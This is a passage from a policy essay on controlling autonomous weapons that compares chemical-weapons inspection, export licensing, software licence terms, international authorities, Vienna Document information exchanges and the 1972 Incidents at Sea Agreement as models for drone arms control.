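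A state may transfer the chemical only to another party to the convention, which may not pass it on. Both states must notify the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspecting body in The Hague, at least thirty days beforehand. This notice period caused problems for hospitals and laboratories that needed tiny amounts of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison used in diagnostic tests, so the parties later agreed that states could notify the OPCW of transfers of up to five milligrams at the time of transfer.

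Before each year begins, a state declares what its approved facilities plan to produce. After the year ends, it declares what they produced, used, transferred and still hold. Inspectors visit the facilities, read the records and check the amounts. The other parties routinely receive the declarations, so rivals can use the same records that help keep a facility within its permitted limits to see what it is doing. If an intelligence service hears that a neighbour is making sarin, its government can check whether the neighbour has declared a laboratory that does so and how much the inspectors found there. However, only the OPCW receives the advance notices of transfers, so they are less useful to a third state that hears of a shipment and has to react the same day.

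In this system, states agreed on the limits in the treaty, each government approves its own facilities, and OPCW inspectors check the results. The OPCW itself does not grant permission. If a state breaks the rules, the other parties can restrict its rights. In 2021, for example, they suspended Syria's voting rights because it had used chemical weapons. Restricting a state's rights is much weaker than withdrawing a licence, because the OPCW cannot close a laboratory.

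The system is also much better at checking what a state declares than at finding what it hides. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its whole declared stockpile. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a nerve agent that Russia had never declared. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Any party may demand a surprise inspection anywhere in another party's territory, but none has in more than 25 years.

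### When the controlled item is a file

Some of this would carry over easily to autonomous weapons. A treaty could list permitted purposes, such as testing defences. A government could approve one range where its engineers fly prohibited drones, and declare every year how many it holds. For large weapons, such as an uncrewed submarine built to hunt ships, a numerical ceiling would work about as well as it does for sarin, since a navy cannot build many of them quickly.

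The ceiling fails for small drones whose danger lies in their software, because even one copy of a program can be duplicated for use in a war. An army that keeps a single prohibited drone for research could install its targeting program on ten thousand drones of the same type that it legally holds as remotely piloted weapons.

Stock accounting also fails for software. An inspector of chemicals starts with last year's stock, adds what the facility produced and received, subtracts what it used or sent away, and compares the result with what is on the shelf. Any shortfall has to be explained. Copying a program leaves the original in place, so the totals balance however many copies have been taken. A thirty-day notice before a transfer is equally hard to enforce if the transfer takes a few seconds and passes no customs post. Inspectors can watch an incinerator burn a drum of mustard gas, but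 they cannot confirm that a state has kept no backup of a program it says it has deleted.

The convention also defines a chemical weapon mainly by purpose, an advantage that the Group gave up. Under that definition, chlorine is legal for treating water but not for filling shells, and a newly invented poison is covered without anyone adding it to a list. Paragraph 25 uses capability instead, so an authority would need to know what software a drone carries before it could decide whether the drone is covered. Whether inspectors could establish that without seeing the code is a separate technical problem.

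An authority could still limit the parts that nobody can copy. It might count warheads, launchers or specialised sensors without knowing how many copies of the program exist. Limiting these parts would restrict the size of a surprise attack, which is what a neighbour fears most. It would also restrict ordinary drones that use the same parts, and an army at war would be unlikely to agree to that.

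### Export licences

Governments already license the sale of weapons abroad. A manufacturer applies to its own government, naming the product, the buyer and the intended use. The buyer usually promises in writing not to pass the weapon on. Officials consider the risks and grant or refuse a licence, sometimes with conditions. Most countries that make drones have officials who know how to issue these licences.

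The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, sets minimum rules for more than 110 states. An exporter must refuse a sale if it knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide or certain war crimes. Otherwise it must assess whether the arms could contribute to serious violations of humanitarian law and whether they would undermine peace and security, and must refuse if there is an "overriding" risk. The peace and security test is wider than a legal review, so an official could refuse to sell a lawful autonomous gun to a country in a border dispute.

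Control Arms' *CSP12 Document Summaries* (2026) reports that governments told one another they base such assessments on the recipient's past conduct, current conditions and likely future developments. They compared the treaty's threshold with that of the European Union, whose members refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk". They also discussed suspending or revoking licences when new information comes in, though the treaty only encourages them to reassess.

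Revoking a licence comes too late for rifles the buyer already has, but it may work better for autonomous weapons. A drone that has to recognise new camouflage needs regular updates, and if the supplier stops sending them, the drone gets steadily worse. The threat of revocation is weaker if the buyer has engineers who can retrain the software, as Ukraine does.

The Arms Trade Treaty covers combat aircraft, missiles and other types of hardware, but has no category for autonomy. An official can therefore license an attack drone under one of the existing categories without asking whether it selects its own targets. A buyer might also buy remotely piloted drones and later add software from another source that lets them select targets. China joined the treaty in 2020, but Russia and the United States are not parties.

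The Wassenaar Arrangement, a looser agreement among 42 states, comes closer to dealing with software. Its members keep common lists of weapons and of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and each member decides on its own licences for the listed items. The lists include software specially designed for listed weapons, but they generally exempt software in the public domain, so they do not cover a targeting program posted online for anyone to download. China and Israel, both large exporters of drones, are not members. Russia is a member, and because members change the lists by consensus, the war in Ukraine has made it hard to agree on new items.

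Wassenaar also shows how licensing can generate information. Twice a year, members tell one another which major weapons they have delivered to non-members. They also report refusals of licences for dual-use goods. If one member approves a sale that another refused within the past three years, it has to inform the rest within sixty days. This rule was meant to stop buyers from trying one supplier after another until one agreed. However, the exchange may not keep a buyer's neighbours from misreading its purchases. They have the most reason to wonder what the weapons are for, but members share the information among themselves, and the neighbours may not be members.

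GovAI's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Need to be Regulated* proposes a treaty that would go further than either arrangement. States would require safeguards against software copying, decide which classes of software should not be public, and restrict transfers of sophisticated hardware. They would also make it a crime to help such weapons spread, including by financing critical materials. GovAI accepts that nothing can stop people from building basic systems independently, and claims only that the treaty would slow the spread of more sophisticated ones. The treaty could be accompanied by a ban.

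Slowing the spread of autonomous weapons has some value. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that armed groups may acquire or modify autonomous weapons that target people, and that criminals and terrorists may use them. An attack by such a group is also easy to mistake for an attack by a state. But controls on hardware cover little of what a small drone needs. Ukrainian military intelligence said in 2025 that a Russian attack drone, the V2U, ran its software on an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer sold for robots and industrial cameras.

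Protection against copying is the most interesting part of GovAI's proposal, because it might make it possible to count copies of software. A manufacturer could encrypt a targeting program so that it ran only on drones with a particular chip and a valid key. An authority could then count keys much as the OPCW counts kilograms of chemicals. This might work for exported weapons, where only the seller holds the keys. It would not restrict the seller's own army, which could issue itself as many keys as it liked. A non-proliferation treaty would also do little about the most dangerous confrontations, such as one between China and the United States, because both sides make their own weapons.

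### Terms set by programmers and suppliers

Private parties also issue licences. A computer program's author owns the copyright and can set the terms on which others use it. Most open-source licences, which let anyone use and change the code, do not restrict what it is used for. Lin and Moon examined whether a licence that forbade use in autonomous weapons could help to control them. They did so because they expected such weapons to rely on open-source software, and because export controls handle software badly. People outside any government can write software, and a manufacturer can change it remotely after the sale.

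The precedents Lin and Moon found were discouraging. The Do No Harm License of 2017 never reached a stable version. Only small projects adopted the Anti-996 License of 2019, a protest against Chinese technology companies that expected employees to work from nine to nine, six days a week. The Hippocratic License, released later that year, had about twenty projects. Many such licences were too vague or too broad to mean much, and their legal force was uncertain. Many programmers also regard political conditions as a threat to open source, and its standard definition rules out licences that discriminate between fields of use. Lin and Moon think that lawyers could probably fix the wording and settle the legal force, and that winning over the programmers would be the hardest part.

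Even a popular licence would be difficult to enforce against an army. The software's author would have to find out what code was inside a foreign missile. If the American government infringed the copyright, the author could sue for damages, but American law does not let a court order the government to stop. Meta's early terms for its Llama models, which anyone could download, forbade military use. In 2024 it emerged that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted one of the models anyway. That November Meta waived the ban for American defence agencies.

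A company that runs a model on its own computers has more power, because it can cut a customer off. That power was at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the US defence department in early 2026. *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (Varella, 2026) recounts that the department pressed Anthropic to change the terms for its model, Claude. The terms prohibited mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without human oversight. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, maintained that current AI was "simply not reliable enough" for such weapons. When the company refused, the government designated it a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers that might expose military systems to sabotage.

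A few hours later, its competitor OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. Under the alleged wording that Varella cites, the department may not use OpenAI's system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". This adds little to Directive 3000.09. The condition is weak because the department, as the licensee, can rewrite that directive whenever it wishes.

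Anthropic kept its terms but lost the military as a customer. In March 2026, when Varella was writing, the military was still using Claude in its war on Iran but planned to phase it out. The presidential memorandum of June then sought to ensure that no supplier could cut the military off. Varella, who campaigns for a treaty, quotes five academics who argued that companies cannot be the last defence against unreasonable demands from governments. The episode supports them, because a supplier's refusal has little effect if the army can find another supplier the same day.

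Such terms would also have the least effect on the weapons that cause the most concern. A drone whose link the enemy has jammed cannot use a model on a company's computers, so its software has to be on board, where the supplier can no longer switch it off. Contract terms matter more for software that helps officers plan attacks, but paragraph 25 does not cover that software.

### Three designs for an international authority

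Every licence described above comes from a national government or a private owner. Rival states might find an international authority more credible, and three kinds have precedents. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets standards that national regulators apply. The OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carry out inspections. A 1946 American plan for atomic energy would have created an international body that granted licences itself.

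| | Sets standards | Inspects | Grants licences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precedent | ICAO | OPCW, IAEA | Plan of 1946 |
| Who would approve a weapon | National authority | National authority, within treaty limits | International authority |
| What states would have to accept | Common tests, and admitting departures from them | Yearly counts and foreign inspectors in depots | A foreign veto over their weapons |
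| What rivals would learn | Which standards a state does not follow | Roughly how much hardware it has | Which weapons have permission |

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 member states, grew out of a convention signed in Chicago in 1944. Its council adopts technical standards by a two-thirds vote. National regulators then certify aircraft and license pilots, and other states must accept those certificates if they meet the minimum standards. A state that cannot or will not follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference, and ICAO informs the other member states. ICAO has also audited national regulators since 1999.

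Müller and Simpson's proposal has the same structure. It is the easiest design for states to accept, because nobody inspects their arsenals and they can refuse a particular standard as long as they admit it. Those admissions would be useful to other states. If a state notified others that its border guns had not passed the common test for responding to warning shots, a neighbour's patrol would know to keep its distance.

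Airlines follow international aviation standards because they want to land abroad, and those from a country with a poor regulator may lose the right to fly to Europe or the United States. Attack drones do not need permission to land, so states would lose little by ignoring standards for autonomous weapons or falsely claiming to meet them. The Chicago convention itself exempts military aircraft, so it does not apply this model to armed forces.

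An inspecting authority would need much more from states, which would have to declare their holdings, open depots and test ranges to foreign inspectors, and pay for the inspections. The IAEA runs inspections of this kind for nuclear material. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, and plans its inspections to detect the loss of that much. Before 1991 its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities without discovering a secret weapons programme, part of which was at the same complex as those facilities. Many states have since agreed to give the agency wider access.

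The OPCW is the closer model, because it applies the same rules to every party. The IAEA mainly inspects states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, whereas the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. An authority for autonomous weapons would be of little use unless it inspected the states that have them, and those states show no sign of agreeing to this. Besides its reservation about source code, Turkey stated for the record, according to the United Nations transcript, that nothing in the Group's report should affect legitimate research, development and industrial activities. The OPCW also took decades to negotiate, and governments accepted its inspectors only after most of them had concluded that chemical weapons were no longer useful, which few believe about drones.

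The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy started from a criticism of inspection. A committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, asked a group of consultants how such control could work. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public electricity company, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of its ideas. The consultants concluded that inspectors would fail if nations ran their own uranium plants. The same plant can make fuel for a power station or material for a bomb, so inspectors would constantly have to guess what the owners intended, and the owners would always know more than the inspectors did.

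The Acheson-Lilienthal Report therefore divided atomic work into dangerous and safe activities. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the world's uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. It would license nations and companies to do the safe work, such as research with small reactors. Anyone else who built a dangerous plant would be committing a violation, whatever reason they gave. The authority would also spread its plants among different countries, so that a government that seized those on its territory would gain no decisive advantage and would give the others plenty of warning.

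This plan was a clever way to keep states from misreading each other's activities. A state would need to know only whether a rival's factory had permission, whereas under most forms of arms control it has to work out what the factory is for. A similar authority for autonomous weapons could publish its licences, so that states could treat an unlisted swarm at the border as a warning.

The plan never came close to being carried out. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and he proposed that the United States give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban and the destruction of existing bombs to come first, and it would not give up its veto. It also had good reason to fear an authority in which the United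 States and its allies would have a majority and whose staff would run mines and factories on Soviet soil. A United Nations commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949. Stalin had been building one throughout the negotiations, so a more generous American offer would probably have failed too.

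Autonomous weapons are less suited to such a plan. Uranium is mined in a limited number of places, and an authority that owned the mines would control every later step. Small drones need motors, cameras and cheap computers, which factories in many countries make by the million. The consultants also hoped that the authority could treat plutonium so that it would run a power station but not make a bomb, but physicists later found this much harder than the report implied. A licence for "safe" drones would depend on a similar distinction, which an operator could reverse in some drones by ticking a box. In 1946 only one country had the atomic bomb, and it offered to give it up on conditions. Dozens of countries now have autonomous weapons or could build them, and none has made a comparable offer.

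## Information that states would exchange in advance

States are unlikely to give an international authority a veto over their weapons, but they can exchange declarations without giving anyone a veto. A useful declaration has to correct a neighbour's mistaken beliefs about those weapons without helping that neighbour win a war.

### What a state could declare

Policy and doctrine are the easiest things to disclose, and the United States has published its directive on autonomous weapons since 2012. A government might announce that in peacetime its forces switch on autonomous attack only with a minister's approval. An enemy would gain little from this announcement, but a neighbour that believed it would be less likely to assume that a drone flying along the border was searching for targets. If the drone did attack, however, the neighbour would be more likely to think a minister had approved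 it.

A state could also describe its review procedures: who approves a weapon, what kinds of test it must pass, and which software updates require a new approval. This would correct any belief that the state deploys weapons without reviewing them. An enemy might work out how long approval takes, and so how fast the army can adapt, but would not learn the test results.

A list of weapon categories would show which drones can select their own targets. It would have helped the captain in the earlier example, who jammed a drone's radio link believing this made it harmless. An enemy would also learn from the list which drones jamming will not stop.

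Sharing the numbers and locations of weapons would keep a neighbour from mistaking an old stock for a new build-up. This matters more for drones than for tanks, because a drone attack needs few of the visible preparations that analysts look for. But an enemy could use a list of depots to choose targets. A state could reduce this danger by reporting only a total for each brigade and the town where the brigade has its headquarters.

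The limits a state sets on autonomous attack are probably the most useful information to exchange, relative to what the state gives up by disclosing them. Suppose a state declares that in peacetime none of its drones may attack within ten kilometres of the border. It gives up almost nothing, since it does not want an attack there anyway, and its neighbour learns that any attack in that strip is either a malfunction or a change of policy. Disclosing wartime limits would give up more, because an enemy that knew the drones never attack lorries would move its ammunition in lorries. A state could therefore declare its peacetime limits and keep the wartime ones secret.

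Test results would show other states how often to expect mistakes. If a state's patrol drones wrongly detect a threat on 1 flight in 1,000 and fly 2,000 times a year, its neighbour should expect about two false alarms a year and might not treat the first as the start of a war. Detailed results would also show an enemy which decoys work. An overall error rate is safer to publish but less informative, because a drone may make many more mistakes near villages than over open country.

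Code is the most revealing item states could exchange, because an enemy could copy it or search it for weaknesses. A neighbouring state that received it would gain less than one might expect, because it could not tell from the code which version a particular drone was carrying.

### How the Vienna Document works

European states have exchanged most of these kinds of information about ordinary forces for decades. The current rules are in the *Vienna Document 2011*, a political commitment rather than a treaty, which applies to the 57 states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). It covers land and air forces in Europe and Central Asia, but not warships or American forces in the United States.

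Each December every state sends the others a description of its forces as of 1 January. The description lists the chain of command, the peacetime location and personnel of each unit down to the brigade or regiment, and the unit's tanks, armoured vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and helicopters. Other states can send teams to check this information. Each year a state must accept one visit for every sixty units it reports, up to fifteen visits.

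A state must also announce a large exercise at least 42 days ahead, and must invite observers if the exercise is larger still. Reaching any one of these numbers is enough:

| Forces taking part | Notice required | Observers required |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Troops | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Battle tanks | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery pieces, mortars and rocket launchers of at least 100 mm | 250 | 250 |
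| Troops landing by sea, helicopter or parachute | 3,000 | 3,500 |

The rules for notifying other states of major military manoeuvres have become much stricter since the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which set the threshold at 25,000 troops and the notice period at 21 days.

A state that is still suspicious can demand an inspection. The other state has to answer within 24 hours and let up to four inspectors look around the area for 48 hours. It need not accept more than three inspections a year. A state can also ask another to explain unusual military activity, and the other state has 48 hours to reply.

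A state can avoid the obligations that a threshold triggers by reporting a number just below it. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced that 12,700 troops would take part in their Zapad exercise, 300 fewer than the number that requires observers. Western governments believed the real number was several times higher. A state also need not announce an exercise until it begins if the troops taking part have had no warning of it.

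The Vienna Document's worst failure came just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. On 10 February 2022, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania used it to ask Belarus how many troops, tanks and guns were taking part in a joint exercise with Russia that started that day. The online encyclopedia article *Vienna Document* reports that Russia's ambassador to Belarus said on television that the forces were below the notification limit and "therefore there is nothing to worry about". NATO put the Russian force in Belarus at about 30,000, and troops from that force advanced on Kyiv two weeks later.

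Declarations can't reassure a neighbour whose fears are correct. But the rules still had some value, because Belarus had promised in the document to give numbers, and that made its refusal a stronger warning than it would otherwise have been.

### Proposals to add autonomous weapons

The Vienna Document requires states to report new types of major weapon, but does not separate autonomous weapons from those that people operate by hand. Egel (2021), in *Reducing Military Risks through OSCE Instruments*, an essay that the Geneva Centre for Security Policy published, suggests four additions. States would:

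- keep a register of the types of autonomous weapon they have
- explain which functions each type performs alone and where a person can intervene
- exchange doctrine, such as a rule that software may select buildings as targets but not people
- let foreign officers watch training, including demonstrations of how an operator takes over

Egel notes that a 2017 SIPRI study using only open sources found 381 types of system with some autonomy, while governments revealed very little.

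Egel would apply these measures to "partially autonomous" weapons, in which people can still intervene, and leave fully autonomous ones to the CCW. A Phalanx gun with a sailor watching it would therefore go on the register, although paragraph 25 now counts it as an autonomous weapon. Limiting the measures this way was sensible in 2021 because it avoided a long argument about definitions and covered weapons that militaries already had.

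Egel cites the OSCE's confidence-building measures for cybersecurity as evidence that it could agree on such measures. It adopted them in 2013 and updated them in 2016, despite the tension between Russia and the United States. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has made this precedent much weaker. China is not a member of the OSCE, so Egel hopes that the measures would become a template for a wider agreement.

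Miotto (2025), in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, does not expect the OSCE to amend the Vienna Document soon. Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, recommends that states inside and outside the OSCE region voluntarily adopt parts of it. Miotto draws on cybersecurity, where even states that distrust each other may exchange doctrine but are unlikely to let rivals observe their exercises. Similarly, an army would not tell an adversary where its AI fails, and experts are unsure how to test such software anyway.

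Miotto would therefore have states disclose information about hardware and plans. If a state sends a drone with AI navigation to its border, the neighbours may care more about why it is there than about how well its software works. The article draws mainly on three chapters of the Vienna Document:

- Under the chapter on defence planning, states would report budgets, research, purchases and doctrine for military AI. They could then question one another about these reports, for example at the OSCE's high-level seminar on military doctrine.
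- Under the chapter on contacts, a state that fields a new type of major weapon has to demonstrate it to the others. It could show an armoured vehicle planning its own route without revealing any code.
- The chapter on risk reduction would supply contact points for accidents.

Miotto leaves out the observation of exercises as too intrusive.

Miotto is probably right about what states would accept, but a neighbour cannot easily separate why an autonomous weapon is there from what its software does. A drone on a border patrol, for example, is much more alarming if it may attack what it finds. Egel's second item would deal with this, and a state can describe how a weapon behaves without disclosing its code.

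### A sample declaration

The following declaration combines both proposals. It is for a battalion equipped with the drone imagined earlier, which hunts self-propelled guns.

| Entry | Declaration for 2027 |
| --- | --- |
| Unit | Drone battalion of the 4th Artillery Brigade, 300 soldiers, based in the same town as the brigade's headquarters |
| Holdings | 240 attack drones with a range of 60 km, and 30 more on order |
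| Functions performed alone | Navigates, then finds, selects and attacks self-propelled guns. Continues for up to forty minutes if it loses its link |
| Human control | An officer marks the search area before launch. Nobody can recall a drone that has lost its link |
| Peacetime limits | Outside the national test range, crews fly without warheads and with autonomous attack locked. No flights within 10 km of a border |
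| Approval | The national licensing authority approved version 3 of the software after 4,750 trial flights with no more than one error |
| Changes | The ministry will report within seven days any update that adds a type of target, lengthens the search or changes what the drone does without its link |
| Withheld | Storage sites, wartime search areas, results against camouflage, code |

The entry on human control is awkward to disclose, but it could be valuable. If one of these drones attacked after a ceasefire, the other side would already know that its owner might have been unable to stop it. The peacetime limits would matter more from day to day. If a drone from this battalion appeared five kilometres from the border, the neighbour would know that it should not be there and could ask why. However, the declaration alone does not let the neighbour check whether the lock is really on.

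### Counting rules made for tanks

The Vienna Document counts tanks because they are a good proxy for the ability to invade. They are hard to hide and slow to build, and a tank changes little in the six months after a state reports it. A state also needs thousands of soldiers to use a few hundred tanks, so the thresholds for troops and tanks tend to apply to the same exercises.

The imagined battalion could practise launching all 240 of its drones in one evening with 300 soldiers, and no threshold in the document would require it to give notice. The threshold of 200 sorties only determines whether a notice about a ground exercise must include air forces. A threshold for drones would need a different unit, such as the number of armed drones a force launches within a day.

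Software causes a deeper problem because it is easy to copy. If the army installed the battalion's program on 10,000 remotely piloted drones one night, its last declaration would understate its autonomous drones by a factor of more than forty, although no drone had moved. A neighbour that knows how easy the change is may also overestimate the number by assuming that the army has already made it.

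The duty to demonstrate new weapons would not help much, because it applies to new types of weapon and allows a year after deployment begins. An update that adds people to the list of targets does not create a new type. A 42-day notice period would not suit software either, because even in peacetime a state that finds a dangerous fault should repair it at once, and its neighbours should want it to. The sample declaration therefore requires notice after certain changes in behaviour. An update that changes what the drone may attack would require a message, but a monthly update that only improves its recognition of guns under netting would not.

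Another solution would be to count every drone that could run the program. The START treaty of 1991 used a similar rule for nuclear missiles. It counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, whatever its actual load, so nobody had to look inside each one. For drones, the total would be enormous, because it would include almost any drone with a camera and a modern computer. Ukraine alone makes millions of drones a year. A neighbour would learn the worst case, which would help it plan a defence but do little to calm anyone in a crisis.

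The rules would also need frequent revision, because software for autonomous weapons may change several times a year. The OSCE has found it hard to revise its rules often. It planned to reissue the Vienna Document at least every five years from 2011, but the 2011 version, which replaced one from 1999, is still the latest.

### How many states report

The UN Register of Conventional Arms, which the General Assembly created in 1991, is the broadest system of voluntary reporting. Governments report their imports and exports of seven categories of major weapon each year, and can add what they hold and what they buy from their own industry. According to *National Reports on Small Arms Exports* (2023), from the UN disarmament office (UNODA), 173 states have reported at least once since the Register began. Annual participation peaked at more than 120 states around 2001 and has since usually been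 below 80. The Register has a heading for armed drones but none for autonomy.

The Arms Trade Treaty requires parties to report their arms exports and imports annually, but they can choose to share these reports only with the treaty's secretariat and one another. The Stimson Center (2025), an American research organisation, could therefore analyse only the public reports. A worried neighbouring state outside the treaty would also see only those.

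Since 1987, parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have exchanged yearly returns on matters such as high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, vaccine factories and unusual disease outbreaks. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the Work of the Organization 2025* (2025) gives a record 113 returns for 2024, up from 105 in 2023 and 17 in 1987. The convention has nearly 190 parties, so about four in ten did not submit a return for 2024.

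In *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 UNIDIR study, Puscas considers these reports from states scant and inconsistent. Some governments lack trained staff, but unwillingness to report is the bigger and more persistent problem. Others unintentionally send wrong information because they are short of time or one agency does not know what another is doing. The forms may also become outdated as the science advances.

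Innocent errors in declarations would be a particular danger with autonomous weapons. If a ministry forgot to list a drone battalion and a neighbour's satellite then photographed it, the neighbour would suspect the ministry of hiding it. The declaration would then have caused the kind of misreading it was supposed to prevent. Any scheme should therefore let states correct their declarations easily and without embarrassment.

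Before the invasion of Ukraine, nearly every OSCE state, including Russia, sent its yearly data under the Vienna Document. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, reported that by February 2023 fifty states had provided data for that year. Armenia, Mongolia, Poland and Ukraine sent theirs late, and Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan had sent nothing for years. Russia was the only other state that had not provided data by then. The United States continued to send its notifications to every state, including Russia.

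In a June 2025 statement (OSCE, 2025), Russia said that its data would inevitably reach states that were not complying with the rules themselves. It also accused Ukraine of no longer providing its annual data and notifications. If that is true, the two armies with the most experience of drone warfare are both outside the exchange.

In 2023, 54 of 57 states took part in the exchange, a much higher share than under the Biological Weapons Convention. But it had lost most of its value because Russia, the state the others most wanted to know about, did not take part. An information exchange on autonomous weapons would also depend on a few states. Honest returns from China and the United States would do more to prevent a war than a hundred returns from countries without such weapons.

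*Trust by Design* (Marijan, 2025), a policy brief from the Canadian institute CIGI, nevertheless recommends a voluntary international registry for military AI. States would report every year on their doctrine, the types of system they are developing or using, their safety measures, and any incidents or near misses. A neutral body such as the Red Cross could hold and assess the data. Marijan argues that "transparency is contagious", because each new participant puts pressure on those that stay out. The biological returns partly support this, although the growth from 17 to 113 took 37 years. The UN Register is evidence against it, since participation there rose for a decade and then fell.

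### What states told UNIDIR they would accept

In May 2024 UNIDIR invited diplomats from all the United Nations' regional groups to a closed workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. They scored possible measures from 1 to 4, first for political acceptability and then for expected impact. Puscas reports the average scores, including these:

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
| --- | --- | --- |
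| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish good practice in testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Regular talks between militaries on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on the most dangerous uses and on principles for them | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish the general method of legal reviews | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| New UN expert group on confidence-building measures for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

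The most acceptable measure would give a neighbouring state very little information about any particular weapon. The participants seem to have known this, because they gave it a lower score for impact. Puscas suggests that some states may have marked down the code of conduct because they want a treaty on autonomous weapons and fear that supporting a code would weaken their position. A new expert group scored low partly because small delegations already struggle to attend all the existing meetings.

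Puscas describes the scores as illustrative, since the workshop included only selected states. Most of the averages are also close together, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 means little. More seriously, none of the measures would have required states to disclose numbers, locations or the limits on a particular weapon. The survey therefore mostly covers less revealing measures, and participants showed some reluctance even about those. They found it more acceptable to pay for training other countries' legal reviewers (3.3) than to publish how their own reviews work (3.0).

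Talks between militaries did well on both measures. They would also suit discussions of peacetime limits, since officers could explain in private how close a patrol can safely come to an automatic gun, without either government having to publish anything.

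## Rules and messages for encounters and malfunctions

A captain may learn from a yearly declaration what a foreign uncrewed boat can do, but not why it has just turned towards their ship. Navies have had rules for such encounters between crewed ships for decades, and several researchers want to extend them to machines.

### The agreement of 1972

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often harassed each other. Captains cut across each other's bows and aimed guns at each other, and pilots flew low over the other side's decks. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. A year later a Soviet bomber flew low past the American aircraft carrier *Essex* and then crashed into the sea, killing the bomber's crew.

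In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Its main rules are:

- Ships must follow the international rules for preventing collisions, and a ship that shadows another must not endanger it.
- Ships and aircraft must not simulate attacks, for example by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. Crews must not shine searchlights at another ship's bridge.
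- Ships must signal when they are about to launch aircraft or are exercising with submarines.
- Each navy must broadcast a warning of dangerous activities, such as missile tests, normally three to five days ahead.

The signals come from an international code all ships use, plus a short list the two navies added, so officers don't need a common language. The agreement restricts only behaviour, so either navy can send as many ships as it likes anywhere on the high seas.

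After an incident, the navies exchange information through their naval attachés. Their officers also met every year to review recent incidents. These meetings were private and mostly excluded diplomats, so an officer could admit a mistake without embarrassing the government. They continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979 and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

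The agreement probably deserves some of the credit for the fall in serious incidents, which are usually put at more than 100 a year in the late 1960s and about 40 a year by the early 1980s. It may not have caused the whole fall. The counts are American and depend on what officers considered serious, and the Soviet navy had grown and had more valuable ships to lose. Better relations in the early 1970s may also have helped, but they cannot explain why the number was still low in the early 1980s, when relations were very bad.

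It did not stop deliberate collisions. In February 1988 two Soviet warships bumped two American ones in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed.

### An agreement for machines

Horowitz and Scharre also propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" in the CNAS paper where they describe how autonomous weapons could mislead a rival. States would tell each other about deployments in disputed areas, follow common rules there, and consult through military channels when something went wrong. Horowitz and Scharre think naval precedents suit the problem because captains used to spend months out of contact with their governments. European states dealt with this through prize law, which governed which ships warships and privateers could attack, how they identified themselves and how they treated captured crews.

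The main argument for such rules is that outsiders can see behaviour but not code. If all uncrewed boats had to turn away when they are one kilometre from a foreign ship, any captain with a radar could check whether a boat did so. If it kept coming, the captain would know something was wrong, though not whether the cause was a fault or an order.

Ideally, the rules would be ones that a state harms itself by breaking. Driving on the right is such a rule where everyone else does it, because a driver who switches sides will crash. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a state could even establish a rule alone, by announcing that its autonomous ships will fire back if fired upon. If every state adopted this "shoot-second" posture, none of the machines would fire first.

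That holds only if the machines can tell when someone has fired at them. Sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, an example from Altmann and Sauer, would make a shoot-second boat open fire. A stricter rule would let the boat fire only after something had hit it, but a small boat might not survive the hit. States might accept this rule in peacetime, when losing a cheap boat matters little, and abandon it when they expect a war. Horowitz and Scharre describe a similar failure in the First World War. Submarines could follow prize law only by surfacing, which exposed them to attack, so their navies stopped following it.

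Horowitz and Scharre also suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts. Fighter pilots already tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath. Those missiles are visible proof that the plane is armed, but anyone can paint a stripe on a drone, autonomous or not. Horowitz and Scharre accept that markings would work only if states had strong reasons to use them honestly, and they warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be worse than none. "Autonomous" is therefore a poor label, since it could describe a boat that steers itself or one that chooses whom to shoot. A more useful signal would state how the boat will respond, such as "armed, will fire if fired upon, keep one kilometre away".

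### Shugart's measures for the Indo-Pacific

Thomas Shugart, a retired American submarine officer, proposed more specific measures for the United States and China in CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024). They would build on a 2014 US-Chinese memorandum on encounters at sea and in the air, its 2015 supplement on aircraft, and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which Pacific navies adopted in 2014.

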